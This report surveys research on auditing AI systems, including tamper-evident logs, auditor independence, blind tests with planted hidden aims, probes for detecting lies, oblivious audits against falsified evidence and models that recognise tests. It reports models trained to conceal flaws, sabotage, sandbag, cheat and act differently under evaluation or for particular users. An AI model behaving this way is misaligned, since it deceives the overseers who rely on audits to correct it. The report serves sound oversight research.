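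One way to do this is with a hash function, which turns any text into a short fingerprint. Changing a single letter gives a completely different fingerprint, and in practice nobody can find another text with the same one. In a chain of hashes, the software calculates each fingerprint from the new entry and the previous fingerprint. The fingerprints in this example are invented and much shorter than real ones.

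| Log entry | Original fingerprint | Fingerprint after someone edits entry 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1. 09:00, prompt set to "Explain our housing policy" | 7c1e | 7c1e |
| 2. 14:00, prompt changed to "Say that polling day is Friday" | b940 | 2f6a |
| 3. 18:00, prompt changed back | e35d | 91c8 |

If the firm later rewrites entry 2 to make it look harmless, the fingerprint of entry 2 changes, and so does the fingerprint of entry 3, which depends on it. But the firm could recalculate the whole chain so that the log looks consistent again. An auditor can then detect the change only if someone outside the firm, such as a regulator, received the fingerprint e35d before the rewrite. Even then, the auditor cannot recover the original wording from the fingerprint.

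Ghanem and Al-Bander recommend a more elaborate version, in which the fingerprints form a tree and outside witnesses hold the top one. An auditor can then confirm that an entry belongs to a log of a million entries by checking about 20 fingerprints, without downloading the whole log.

Neither method helps if an entry was false or incomplete from the start. Ghanem and Al-Bander describe a monitoring service that checked public web addresses and read at most 8,388,608 bytes of each page. For 74 addresses, it stopped at exactly that limit. The fingerprint of such a reading would be correct but would cover only part of the page. They therefore want each important record to state whether the observation finished, what it was meant to cover and what it left out.

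### Grading an audit's independence

Ghanem and Al-Bander also propose grading an audit from 0 to 3 on the independence of its auditor, tools and evidence. They designed the scheme for AI agents (systems that act with little supervision), which would include the canvassing chatbot.

| Grade | Auditor | Tools | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Reviews its own work | Same model and software as the audited system | The system's own account |
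| 1 | Another team in the same company | Different version of the model, some shared software | Ordinary company logs |
| 2 | Outside firm that the company pays | Different model family, vendor and software | Signed logs with an outside witness |
| 3 | Someone else appoints and pays the auditor, who has enforceable access | No shared AI components | Records from secure hardware that proves which code ran |

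The audit's overall grade is the lowest of the three. If another team at the firm tested the chatbot using the same language model and ordinary logs, the grades would be 1, 0 and 1, so the audit would get a 0. The accounting firms that audit platforms under the Digital Services Act could get no more than 2, because the platforms pay them.

The grade for tools reflects the fact that similar models make similar mistakes. If the chatbot and its AI auditor each miss a fraction p of faults, and their misses have a correlation of ρ, then

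chance that both miss a fault = p² + ρp(1 − p)

When p is 10% and the misses are independent, 1% of faults get past both. With a correlation of 0.44, about 5% do. Ghanem and Al-Bander derive that correlation from a study in which nine AI judges from seven model families were worth about two independent opinions. Those judges were rating text, so AI auditors might do better or worse.

In Ghanem and Al-Bander's mathematical model, an outside firm that uses the audited system's own model family catches and reports 8.9% of the faults the system missed, for the types of fault it handles worst. An in-house team with different tools and secure records catches and reports 51.6%. These figures come from chosen assumptions, not measurements, but they are a useful warning against judging independence only by who employs the auditor.

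The single grade can also mislead, so a reader needs all three numbers. The in-house team gets only a 1, but in the model it catches more than an audit with a 2 in every column, which catches 45.8%.

### Privacy

Messages about voting reveal people's political opinions, which EU data protection law treats as especially sensitive. A party that kept every conversation would have a file on thousands of voters that it could misuse or lose. The EU's amended text confirms that privacy law applies to personal data processed under the AI Act, so a duty to keep logs does not override privacy law.

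Many of the records that matter most for investigating manipulation contain nothing about individual voters. System prompts, ranking weights, model versions and changes to settings show what a company told its system to do, and the company could keep these for years. It could keep full conversations for a shorter time, or keep only a random sample. Because a sample can easily miss rare harms, the company would need software to search all the conversations for serious problems before deleting them. The appliedAI Institute also advises companies to define who can read logs and under what conditions.

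Removing an entry from a chain of hashes breaks the chain. To delete messages while keeping the chain intact, the firm can store each message separately and put only its fingerprint in the chain, calculated from the message and a secret random number. If the fingerprint were calculated from the message alone, someone with the log could guess a likely message, such as "I'm voting for Smith", and see whether the fingerprint matched. If an independent body keeps the secret number for a while after the message is deleted, a voter who complains can give an auditor her own copy to check against the fingerprint.

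## How much access an auditor needs: tests with planted flaws

Records can show what a company told its chatbot to do, but training can also give a model habits or aims that nobody wrote down. An auditor who looks for a hidden aim and finds nothing cannot tell whether the model has none or the search missed it. Researchers therefore test auditing methods on models in which they have planted flaws.

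In a blind test, one team trains a hidden aim or habit into a model, usually along with a tendency to deny it. Other teams, who don't know what the flaw is, investigate with whatever access the organisers allow. The organisers then compare the teams' answers with what was planted. Giving the teams different access provides some evidence about which kinds matter.

### Anthropic's hidden aim

In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic ran the best-known test of this kind, on a version of the company's model Claude Haiku 3.5. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) describe the planted aim, which was to exploit biases in reward models. Developers train reward models to predict how much people will approve of a chatbot's answer. Marks's team first trained Claude on invented documents about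 a fictitious University of Oxford study, which listed 52 biases that all reward models supposedly share. They then trained it to exploit 47 of these biases in its answers and to hide this. The biases ranged from harmless ones, such as a preference for recipes with chocolate, to dangerous ones, such as an aversion to recommending that users see a doctor.

The result resembled the flattery in ChatGPT's April 2025 update, except that this model's hidden aim was to please the scoring software, called a reward model, instead of the user. To win, a team had to find the aim behind the model's odd habits. A habit such as putting chocolate in an omelette was easy to notice, but it did not suggest that the model was trying to please a reward model.

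*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams succeeded. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) point out in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* that access to the model's weights and training data led to success, while the team that could only send queries through an API, the programming interface customers use, failed.

One losing team is weak evidence about black-box access, since it may have been less skilled or less lucky than the others. The same people cannot repeat the test, because they now know the answer. In *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025), Anthropic avoided this problem by replacing the human teams with an AI agent that can start afresh any number of times. A single agent tended to fixate on an early idea and found the aim in only 13% of attempts. Pooling the findings of many agents raised the success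 rate to 42%. The most useful tools were a search of the training data and software that reads the model's internals.

### The techniques

The table explains the main techniques that researchers have used in this test and its successors.

| Technique | How it works | Access needed |
|---|---|---|
| Training-data search | The auditor searches the training documents by meaning, for example for anything about reward models | Outside-the-box |
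| Sparse autoencoder | A second network breaks the model's activations into "features", many of which match a recognisable topic | White-box |
| Activation oracle | A language model answers the auditor's questions about another model's activations | White-box |
| Natural-language autoencoder | One model describes an activation in words, and another tries to rebuild the activation from the description. Training rewards descriptions that make this possible | White-box |
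| Steering | The auditor adds a pattern to the activations, such as one associated with honesty, and sees how the answers change | White-box |
| Prefilling | The auditor writes the first words of the model's answer and lets the model continue | Black-box, with control over the format |
| User sampling | The auditor makes the model write the user's next message, where its training to keep quiet may not apply | Black-box, with control over the format |
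| Text completion | The auditor gives the model ordinary text to continue, without the chat format | Black-box, with control over the format |

Some of the white-box tools' early success may have come from their training data. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that sparse autoencoders had helped the AI agents only when the autoencoders' training data included the invented Oxford documents. Such a tool might mainly be a complicated way to search for incriminating text. An auditor of a commercial chatbot cannot count on finding a document that describes the chatbot's flaws.

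Agents using natural-language autoencoders found the planted aim without access to the training data, and the autoencoders' descriptions sometimes named the fictitious study. Sparse autoencoders trained only on general text did not help.

More access could also make agents less effective. Agents that could search only the data from the first stage of training, which contained the invented documents, did better than agents that could search all of it. The agents with full access mostly searched the later stages, where they expected to find the cause of bad behaviour.

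The descriptions can also be false. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that if a text mentions a royal dynasty, the tool may name a king who does not appear in it. They put more trust in claims that recur over several neighbouring words. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, have since reduced the number of false claims, but found that training such a tool for longer can make it worse at some auditing tasks.

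### AuditBench

A test with a single planted aim cannot show which auditing techniques work in general. Sheshadri and colleagues, several of them at Anthropic or in its fellows programme, therefore planted 14 behaviours in Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta. Many are ways of influencing users, such as flattery, building emotional attachment, agreeing with users who are wrong, and quietly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. For each behaviour, the team made four versions of the model, combining two ways of planting the behaviour with two ways of training the model not to confess it, which gave 56 models.

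An AI investigator, the small model Claude Haiku 4.5, examined each model 16 times with each set of tools. It could submit ten guesses and succeeded if any of them was right. This rule is generous, because clients would be unlikely to trust an auditor who made nine false accusations for each true one.

| Tools added to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Text completion, with a second AI writing many varied prompts | 58.0% |
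| User sampling, with the same help | 53.2% |
| Prefilling, with the same help | 51.6% |
| Any of these three without the help | 34.5% to 35.0% |
| Transcripts from Petri, an automated tester | 30.9% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools were all black-box, but ordinary chat windows do not offer them. An auditor who wanted to use them on a commercial chatbot would therefore have to ask the company for control over the format.

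Tools that read or alter the model's internals raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest group of models, which had learned the behaviour from written descriptions and had milder training against confessing. The tools made almost no difference when models had learned from example conversations instead, and they lowered success by 3.5 to 3.8 points when models had tougher training against confessing. Steering towards honesty lowered success the most because it often made models admit to faults they did not have, which the investigator then pursued.

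Averages hide some large differences between behaviours. In one easy version of the model that was sceptical of AI regulation, ordinary chat found the behaviour in 1 of 16 attempts. A sparse autoencoder raised this to 8 by showing features about AI governance, and an activation oracle raised it to 14. But prefilling and text completion, with a second AI's help, each reached 15. Another model gave only positive feedback to people from Anthropic. No white-box tool helped find this, but user sampling succeeded in 14 or 15 of 16 attempts because the model kept generating users who said they worked there.

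These figures measure the investigator as well as its tools. In two thirds of the attempts where text completion was available, the investigator never used it. For a model that cheated on impossible programming tasks, the sparse autoencoder showed features related to the format of programming problems, but the investigator still asked general questions about puzzles. A more capable investigator might get more out of the same evidence.

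How hard the test is also depends on how the researchers planted the flaw. *How to train your model organism* (2026) found a correlation of 0.79 between how often a model put its planted bias into words and how often black-box audits succeeded. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) screened 13 AuditBench models, and only seven showed their supposed behaviour clearly enough to pass. Its method, which retrains a limited number of a model's parameters, worked on all seven. An auditor may therefore miss a planted flaw because the flaw is weak.

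### Obvious and hidden flaws

Two more blind tests show how much the result depends on concealment. In Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues' *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (2026), Anthropic trained three models to sabotage the company's work, but not to hide it, and mixed them with two harmless ones. An Anthropic researcher sorted all five correctly within two hours, helped by an AI agent that had produced about 2,100 test conversations.

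The agent's own report and scores would have exposed only one of the three saboteurs. The agent had flagged damning conversations with the other two, but its average scores over thousands of conversations hid this evidence. The researcher found it by reading the highest-scoring conversations. An auditor who sees only a company's average scores could easily miss similar evidence.

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), from the UK AI Security Institute and its partners, set auditors a harder problem. They had to identify which of five models were sandbagging, or deliberately doing worse on a test than they could, while an opposing team tried to fool them. After 160 hours of work, the auditors had classified only one model correctly and had wrongly flagged all three that weren't sandbagging. When they could also retrain the models, they classified two correctly,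 which is still worse than the average result of random guessing. Examining the models' internals gave better evidence of sandbagging than questioning them did, but it also produced false alarms. White-box access was therefore not enough for these auditors to identify sandbagging reliably, though the study tested only one team on five models.

### Faults that nobody planted

Planted flaws may be easier to detect by looking inside the model than natural ones. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) looked for odd behaviour that had arisen naturally. For example, when asked to explain a script, Google's open model Gemma 3 said in 26 of 30 attempts that randomNum(10, 2) returned numbers from 2 to 9, when the correct range was 2 to 11. The function's inputs were named "max" and "min". When the researchers renamed them "a" and "b", the mistake occurred only once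 in 30 attempts, so the names had caused most of the errors.

This investigation needed only black-box access, and similar ones cost about $1 to $2 each. The team used thousands of such investigations to test whether three tools that read activations (activation oracles, natural-language autoencoders and sparse autoencoders) helped an AI predict whether a given change to a prompt would change the model's behaviour. The AI predicted no better with any of the tools than from the conversation alone, and the result was the same when different AIs made the predictions.

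Karvonen and colleagues suggest that a planted flaw often shows up as an idea unrelated to the conversation, such as reward models in a discussion of omelettes. The cause of a natural fault is usually something already in the prompt. The tools tended to show the cause and the faulty behaviour, but not the connection between them. The natural-language autoencoder's output included the causal link for only 0.6% of the changes that affected the behaviour.

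Marks, who led the 2025 test, also supervised this study, so its result is hard to attribute to hostility toward such tools. The study's design does limit what it shows, because the predictor could read the model's internals but not alter them, and an auditor with black-box access could simply try the changed prompt. The tools are most needed where no such experiment is possible, and they might do better there. But if the tools fail when researchers can check their answers, auditors have less reason to trust answers that nobody can check.

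### The dispute over black-box access

Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024) argue in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that queries alone cannot support strong conclusions, because nobody can try every input. An auditor who draws N conversations at random from real use and finds no fault can be 95% confident that the true fault rate is below about 3/N. After 3,000 conversations without a fault, the rate could still be almost 1 in 1,000.

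That limit holds only for conversations like those in the sample. If a fault appears only in rare circumstances, even a much larger test may miss it. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026) reports that black-box methods missed a planted loyalty unless the auditors knew whom the model was loyal to.

Casper and colleagues add several practical objections. A chatbot may look safe only because a separate filter catches its bad answers, and a black-box auditor cannot test the chatbot and the filter separately. A company that knows the test questions can train the model to pass the test without fixing the fault. Chatbots' explanations of their answers also tend not to match how they reached those answers.

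An auditor who has a model's weights can calculate which changes to an input are most likely to make the model fail. Retraining the model slightly can reveal harmful abilities that its developer suppressed but didn't remove. Documents help an auditor decide what to test. For example, if they show that the people who rated a chatbot's answers were unrepresentative, the auditor knows which biases to test for.

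In one of their examples, about sycophancy, an auditor wants to know whether a chatbot panders to users' politics. If nothing in the model's activations distinguishes users who have said they are liberal from those who have said they are conservative, the model can hardly treat them differently. This would be better evidence than any number of good answers. But auditors are unlikely to find it often, because a capable chatbot needs to keep track of what users have told it. If the activations do distinguish the two groups, the auditor still has to find out whether the difference affects the answers, a kind of causal link that Karvonen and colleagues' tools rarely showed.

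Sarah Cen and Rohan Alur, in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024), argue that an informative audit needs at least black-box access. Such access provides evidence about the actual system, while documents may not. Auditors can use the same method on any model, however it works inside, and can repeat queries cheaply. Companies also risk less by allowing it. Cen and Alur write that the results are sure to match how the system behaves in practice. This is too optimistic, because a company could give an auditor different answers from those users get.

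The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest. Cen and Alur call black-box access necessary but not sufficient, and ask when an auditor needs more. The blind tests give mixed evidence on that question. In AuditBench, good black-box techniques beat every white-box tool, but in the 2025 test, access to the training data was a great advantage.

### Access, data and computing power together

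The most systematic study of this question, by Goyal, Cen and Ho at Carnegie Mellon and Stanford, appeared on 25 November 2026. They varied access to the model, the number of queries and computing power together. For each combination, they trained a probe, a small neural network that stands in for the auditor, and measured how well it did. They ran every combination 64 times. If two combinations do equally well, an auditor can trade one resource for another.

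| | Fairness gap | Falsified audit evidence | Lies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question for the probe | How far apart are the model's average decisions for two groups? | Did the company report the model's answer to this query, or its answer to a different one? | Is this chatbot's reply a lie? |
| Models audited | 1,650 small classifiers | 1,500 small classifiers | Four language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters |
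| Number of queries | Between 4 and 100 for each estimate | Up to 1,400 for each classifier | Between 100 and 3,000 transcripts for each language model |
| Size of the probe | 500 to 200,000 parameters | 500 to 100,000 | About 1,200 to 30,000 |
| What helped most | Queries and computing power | Access | Access to one internal layer |

More queries reduced the average error in estimates of the fairness gap, which runs from 0 to 1, by 0.04 to 0.10 when the probe was reasonably large. A larger probe reduced the error by 0.02 to 0.10, and more access reduced it by only 0.01 to 0.03.

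Sampling error explains most of this. Suppose a model approves about half the applicants in each group and the auditor divides n queries equally between the groups. The standard error of the estimated gap is then about 1/√n, which is 0.5 with 4 queries and 0.1 with 100. Looking inside the model does not make the sample larger. The same reasoning should apply to an audit that compares how much reach a feed gives to posts from two parties. The auditor would probably gain more from extra simulated users than from the ranking model's weights, unless the aim was to learn why the gap exists.

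For the other two tasks, the measure was AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). It is the chance that the probe gives a higher score to a randomly chosen lie than to a randomly chosen honest reply:

AUROC = P(score of a lie > score of an honest reply)

The AUROC is the share of pairs, each made up of one lie and one honest reply, in which the lie has the higher score, with ties counting as half. Suppose a probe scores two lies at 0.9 and 0.4, and two honest replies at 0.6 and 0.1. The lie has the higher score in three of the four pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect probe gives 1.

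In the second task, the company answered some queries with the model's response to a different input, chosen to reverse the decision while looking plausible. Probes given only the decisions scored about 0.50, however many queries or parameters they had. Adding the model's raw score raised the result by 0.08 on average. Adding the internal layer nearest the output raised it by another 0.06, the middle layer by almost nothing, and the layer nearest the input by 0.05. With all of this access, the average was still only about 0.69, though that includes very small probes and very small samples. The classifiers were tiny, with five inputs each, so the figures may not carry over to a chatbot.

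### Detecting lies

The third task used real language models. For each one, Goyal and colleagues took conversations in which a user asked whether a statement was true and hidden instructions told the model either to answer truthfully or to deceive. They counted a reply as a lie if the model had instructions to deceive and gave a wrong answer to something it otherwise got right. The probe saw the question and the reply, but not the instructions. These are the average AUROC scores:

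| | 100 transcripts | 3,000 transcripts |
|---|---|---|
| No internal layers | About 0.73 | 0.90 |
| One internal layer | 0.92 | 0.98 |

The 0.73 is calculated from the reported gain of 0.17 with the extra transcripts. Using a single internal layer with 100 transcripts thus worked slightly better than using 3,000 transcripts without it. Each further layer added 0.01 or less, and making the probe 25 times larger added at most 0.035 with 3,000 transcripts.

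The value of access varied between models. The probes scored 0.78 on Mistral and 0.91 on Gemma using only the text of the replies, and full access raised those scores by 0.21 and 0.08, respectively. Mistral was also the only model for which extra transcripts could make up for missing layers. A regulator who based access requirements on tests of Gemma would set them too low for Mistral.

A probe with a high AUROC can still raise many false alarms when lies are rare. A probe that scores 0.98 might catch 90% of lies and wrongly flag 5% of honest replies. If 100 of 100,000 replies were lies, it would catch 90 of them but also flag 4,995 honest replies, so fewer than 2% of its alarms would be correct. An auditor could use it to choose which conversations to read, but not to decide whether a particular reply was a lie.

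The probes did much worse on kinds of lie that were not in their training data. With full access and the most data, their average score fell from 0.99 to 0.67. The probes for Llama and Mistral scored 0.49 and 0.47, no better than guessing, on one new kind, in which the model lied by choosing a different answer from the one it gave under neutral conditions. More transcripts of the original kind usually made the probes slightly worse on new kinds, and more access sometimes did too. Goyal and colleagues suspect that the probes had partly learned to recognise the effects of an instruction to lie, which would be of little use with a chatbot that deceives people without being told to.

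### Detecting a fault without explaining it

An auditor can often establish that a model has a fault without understanding the model. A probe scores a reply without giving a reason, but a blind test can prove that the probe works on known cases. That may be enough to conclude that a chatbot fails a stated criterion. Verma and colleagues' distinction between auditability and explainability holds to that extent.

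The results on unfamiliar lies show why an explanation of the probe matters. Nobody knows exactly what the probe responds to, so nobody can predict where it will stop working. An auditor who used it and found no lies could report only that the chatbot did not tell the kinds of lies in the tests.

Experiments like the one with the renamed inputs partly explain a mistake. They identify what in the prompt causes it, which lets the auditor predict when it will happen again, but they don't show how the model's internal computations produce it. That is enough for many purposes. For example, a regulator who learned that a chatbot agrees with false medical claims whenever the user mentions being a nurse could demand a correction without knowing anything about the model's activations.

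### Trade secrets and secure access

Companies resist giving auditors more access because it could expose trade secrets and personal data. A stolen copy of the weights could also let someone use a model without its safeguards. These risks are real, but companies have an interest in exaggerating them. While lobbying on the EU's AI Act in 2021, Google claimed there would always be better ways to verify a system's performance than "direct access to source code", such as testing its inputs and outputs. Casper and colleagues call the claim unsubstantiated. Black-box access also carries risks. Goyal and colleagues cite research in which outsiders used an API to extract training data or work out details of a model's design.

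Casper and colleagues describe several ways to let auditors examine a model without letting them take it away:

- **Remote access.** The auditor sends tests to the company's computers, which run them on the model's internals and return the results. The auditor could first develop the tests on a mock model with mock data.
- **Secure rooms.** The auditor works on the company's premises, much as more than 300 inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency do at nuclear facilities.
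- **Legal duties.** Contracts and professional rules punish auditors who leak secrets or have conflicts of interest, as in financial auditing.

Remote access is hard to design because results that look harmless can reveal a lot. A small part of the weights may reveal little, but someone can reconstruct the model from certain products of weights and activations. Casper and colleagues therefore want a process for settling disputes when a company objects to a request. They also point out that employees may be a greater danger to trade secrets than auditors are, because AI companies regularly recruit each other's researchers.

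The lie-detection results suggest a compromise. For each internal layer, the probes used 256 numbers per reply, averaged over the whole text. A company could supply these numbers for one layer without handing over any weights, and the auditor would get most of the benefit that Goyal and colleagues measured. This would not replace a search of the training data or let the auditor retrain the model. The company would also calculate the numbers itself, so the auditor would need a way to check that they came from the model the public uses.

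## Companies and models that behave differently under audit

An auditor who relies on a company for evidence has to assume that the evidence matches what users get. But the company may supply falsified audit evidence, meaning answers, data or models that differ from the real ones. Even if the company is honest, its model may detect the auditor or the test and behave differently.

### Faulty, changed and missing data

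Meta's Ad Library is a public archive of advertisements that anyone can search by keyword. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 Reuters report on how Meta responded when Japanese regulators used the library to look for scams. Meta tracked the keywords and celebrity names they searched for, ran the same searches repeatedly and deleted the scam advertisements it found. The library was still accurate, because those advertisements had really been removed, but the regulators' searches no longer showed how many scams remained elsewhere. Meta also avoided the cost of checking advertisers systematically.

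In other cases there is less sign of a plan. Godinot and colleagues list several:

- In 2021 it emerged that Facebook had given researchers data with a serious error, which undermined work they had already published.
- Two studies found that TikTok's research API, the official channel for academics, returned data that did not reflect what users experienced.
- Social Science One, a partnership meant to give academics access to Facebook data, faced repeated delays.
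- X did not give researchers data that EU law entitled them to, which contributed to its €120 million fine in December 2025.

Meta's changes to its feed during the 2020 election study are another example. Researchers notice when data don't arrive, but data that contain errors or come from a changed system can look normal.

### Hiding the questions from the company

Godinot and colleagues propose a defence called an oblivious audit, in which the company answers the auditor's questions without knowing which ones count. They developed it for models that make yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to approve a loan. The auditor compares how often two groups of people get a yes, and the company fails if the gap exceeds an agreed limit.

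In an ordinary audit of this kind, the company sees every question, and a few altered answers can change the result. With 400 cases split evenly between the groups, two altered answers are enough to hide a gap of one percentage point. The oblivious audit has four steps:

1. The company and the auditor agree on a large pool of cases.
2. The company runs its model on the whole pool and sends the auditor a fingerprint of the answers, which would expose any later change, as in a tamper-evident log.
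3. The auditor picks a random sample of cases and retrieves the answers to those without revealing which they are.
4. The auditor calculates the gap between the groups in the sample.

The third step uses a technique called private information retrieval. Suppose the pool has four cases, with the answers 1, 0, 1 and 1, and the auditor wants the third. The auditor encrypts the list 0, 0, 1, 0 and sends it to the company. The company can multiply each answer by the matching encrypted number and add up the results without decrypting anything. The total is 0 + 0 + 1 + 0 = 1, and only the auditor can read it. The company does the same arithmetic on all four answers, so it cannot tell which one the auditor wanted.

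The company still knows the pool and can falsify answers in it, but it can't limit the changes to the cases in the audit. To be fairly sure of passing, it has to alter more answers, enough to narrow the gap across the whole pool. It also has to narrow the gap by more than the limit requires, because a random sample may have a larger gap than the pool does.

To catch the company, the auditor also needs some cases whose true answers are known from elsewhere, for example from the public version of the service. If the company has altered a share s of its answers and the auditor can check k of them, the chance of finding at least one altered answer is

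P = 1 − (1 − qs)ᵏ

where q is the chance that the company fails to recognise a given check. If q is 80% and the auditor has 50 checks, the chance is about 87% when the company has altered 5% of its answers, but only 18% when it has altered 0.5%.

Godinot and colleagues trained models on three public datasets and calculated what would happen if a company tried to hide half of the gap between two groups. The table gives some of their results for an auditor with 50 checks.

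| Model's task and groups compared | Altered answers, ordinary audit | Altered answers, oblivious audit | Chance of detection, ordinary | Chance of detection, oblivious |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting reoffending, by race | 39 of 1,389 | 156 of 2,778 | 68% | 90% |
| Predicting credit card default, by gender | 38 of 6,750 | 152 of 13,500 | 20% | 36% |
| Detecting hate speech, by language | 7 of 18,225 | 26 of 36,450 | 1.5% | 2.8% |

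The defence barely helped with hate speech, where the gap was tiny and the smaller group made up only about 8% of the pool. The detection rates are calculated from the formula, and nobody has yet tried the method on a company that was really cheating. The rates also depend on how cautious the company is. The counts for the oblivious audit are for a company that removes the whole gap from the pool. A company more willing to risk failing would alter fewer answers, and the advantage over an ordinary audit would shrink.

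Retrieving the answers takes little time or bandwidth. One retrieval takes about a millisecond from a 128 KiB store, which has room for about a million yes-or-no answers. It takes 3.6 seconds and 2.4 MiB of traffic from an 8 GiB store. These figures exclude the initial setup. The company must also run its model on the whole pool, which was twice the size of the sample in these experiments. This takes very little computation for a small classifier but could take a lot for a chatbot that writes long replies.

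The pool also has to be fixed in advance, which works for single questions but not for long chatbot conversations, where the user's next message depends on the chatbot's last reply. Running the model on encrypted questions would remove the need for a pool, but Godinot and colleagues consider that too slow and restrictive for now.

### Comparing with what ordinary users get

A simpler safeguard is to collect more answers from outside. In the credit card example, doubling the checks from 50 to 100 would raise an ordinary audit's chance of detection from 20% to 36%, the same as the oblivious audit achieves with 50. Hiding the questions is therefore most useful when outside answers are scarce or expensive, as they would be for loan decisions. Outside answers from a public chatbot are cheap to collect, and an auditor with enough of them would not need the company's answers.

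Answers collected outside a company's official test access matter because falsified answers may look plausible by themselves, as they did in Goyal and colleagues' experiment. But two ordinary users of a feed or chatbot can also get different results, so one mismatch doesn't prove falsification, and the auditor has to compare rates. Suppose an auditor asks a chatbot the same 200 questions through the official access and through ordinary accounts, and finds flattery in 5% of the first set of answers and 12% of the second. A gap that large is unlikely to be chance, but it could have an innocent cause, such as the company testing a new version on some users. The auditor would therefore need to know which version produced each answer.

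Volunteers can help by giving the auditor copies of their own feeds or chats to compare with the company's records of what they saw. This works even if the volunteers aren't typical users, because the auditor is only checking whether those records are correct.

### Models that respond to who is asking

Even when a company gives auditors the same model it gives everyone else, the model may treat them differently from other people. *User awareness in frontier models* (Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues), published by the non-profit laboratory Transluce in August 2026, tested this by keeping the tasks the same and varying only who the user appeared to be. The experiment used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, which shows the model a logged-in user's email address. The model also saw a note with the user's name and employer or job.

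The researchers made up 280 identities, 70 in each of four groups: well-known people in AI, unknown people with the same employers, celebrities from other fields, and members of the general public. Claude then did four tasks in which the user's identity should not have mattered. It predicted what it would do in an ethical dilemma, estimated its chance of solving hard exam questions, graded other answers, and responded to requests that might be harmful.

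The average effects were small. With well-known people in AI, Claude was 1.4 percentage points less confident that it would act as it had said, and 1.5 points less confident of solving the exam questions. It gave grades 0.11 points lower on a ten-point scale. It also stopped to reason more often, by 4 points in the ethical dilemmas and 10 points on the borderline requests. Unknown employees of the same organisations had a similar but weaker effect on its confidence and grading.

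Some individuals had much larger effects. When the user appeared to be Amanda Askell, who leads the training of Claude's character at Anthropic, Claude's confidence in its own behaviour fell by 5 points and it was 7.3 points less likely to treat her borderline requests as suspicious. The researchers found no evidence that anyone had sought special treatment, and they think the special treatment arose by accident in training.

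They then tested Askell's identity on 24 models from six families. When the user was identified as Askell, 22 of the models were less confident about their own behaviour than they were with ordinary users, and for 16 the drop was statistically significant. Older models often mentioned the user's identity in their written reasoning. GLM-4.6 did so in 64% of cases and Claude Opus 4.5 in 30%. The latest Claude and GPT models did so in less than 3% of cases, although their answers still shifted. Gemini 3.5 Flash was an exception among recent models, at 63%.

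A model may recognise the user without mentioning them in its reasoning. The researchers could read only summaries of Claude Sonnet's reasoning, which might leave out such mentions. But Sonnet's confidence still dropped when they switched its reasoning off, so the drop does not depend on the model writing anything about the user. An auditor who searched the reasoning for signs of special treatment would therefore miss most of it.

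The experiment probably overstates how widespread the problem is. Zhong and colleagues chose tasks that had shown an effect in a pilot and dropped others that had not, including one in which the model judged whether transcripts showed cheating. They suspect that the user's identity matters less when questions are clear-cut. Most of the tasks also measured what Claude said about itself or how it graded, not how well it did important work. Still, auditors can easily guard against the effect by repeating a test under several identities, including ordinary ones, and can do the same when they use a model to grade another model's answers.

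### Models that recognise a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is probably being tested. Published rates are hard to compare because testers count different things.

| Model | What the testers counted | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Tests that it correctly identified as tests | 80% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Interactions in which it disclosed that it knew | 2.3% |
| Claude Mythos 5.2, before release | Runs in which it considered whether it was being evaluated | 96% |
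| Claude Mythos 5.2 | Test transcripts in which awareness seemed to shape a choice | 43% |

The figures for Opus 4.6 come from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), as quoted in IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness*. Opus 4.6's predecessor recognised fewer tests (72%) but disclosed this more often (11%). The 96% is from one of the tests behind AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), published on 2 December, and appears in 凤凰网's Chinese news report *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026). Anthropic produced the 43% by having an AI investigator examine the model's internal activations. Anthropic's three previous models scored 32% to 36%. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that Chinese models went from almost no evaluation awareness to nearly the US level within months.

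The 96% means that the model's reasoning almost always raised the possibility of a test during that particular test. To know whether the model could tell tests from real work, one would also need to know how often it has the same thought with real users. If it wondered about a test in 90% of ordinary tasks too, the thought would barely help it distinguish the two, but if that rate were 2%, the model would have a reliable cue for behaving differently. The figure also doesn't show that the thought made the model behave any better or worse.

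Anthropic's 43% figure is closer to what an auditor needs, since it counts only cases where awareness seemed to affect a choice. But cheema (2026) objects in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that the company says little or nothing about how much the model's behaviour changed, or in which direction. The objection is reasonable, because the direction varies.

*Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, by two OpenAI researchers (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026), examines what six models do when they meet a warning, a restriction or an obstacle during a long task. All six did worse in tests than in comparable real use. Telling the models that they were in a test made no significant difference. Telling them the purpose of the test did change the results, and the correct purpose moved them in the opposite direction from a wrong one. A model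 that misunderstands a test can therefore look less safe than it is.

Other evidence points the opposite way. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) tested Claude Fable 5.2, the public version of the same model as Mythos 5.2, on a task designed to tempt it to cheat. It cheated in 34% of attempts, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a line stating that the task was part of a benchmark measuring behaviour. The same line reduced the previous version's rate only from 57% to 53%. The work took a few days and covered a single task, and peralice calls it very tentative. If the result holds up, a good score on such a test could mean only that the model had detected the test.

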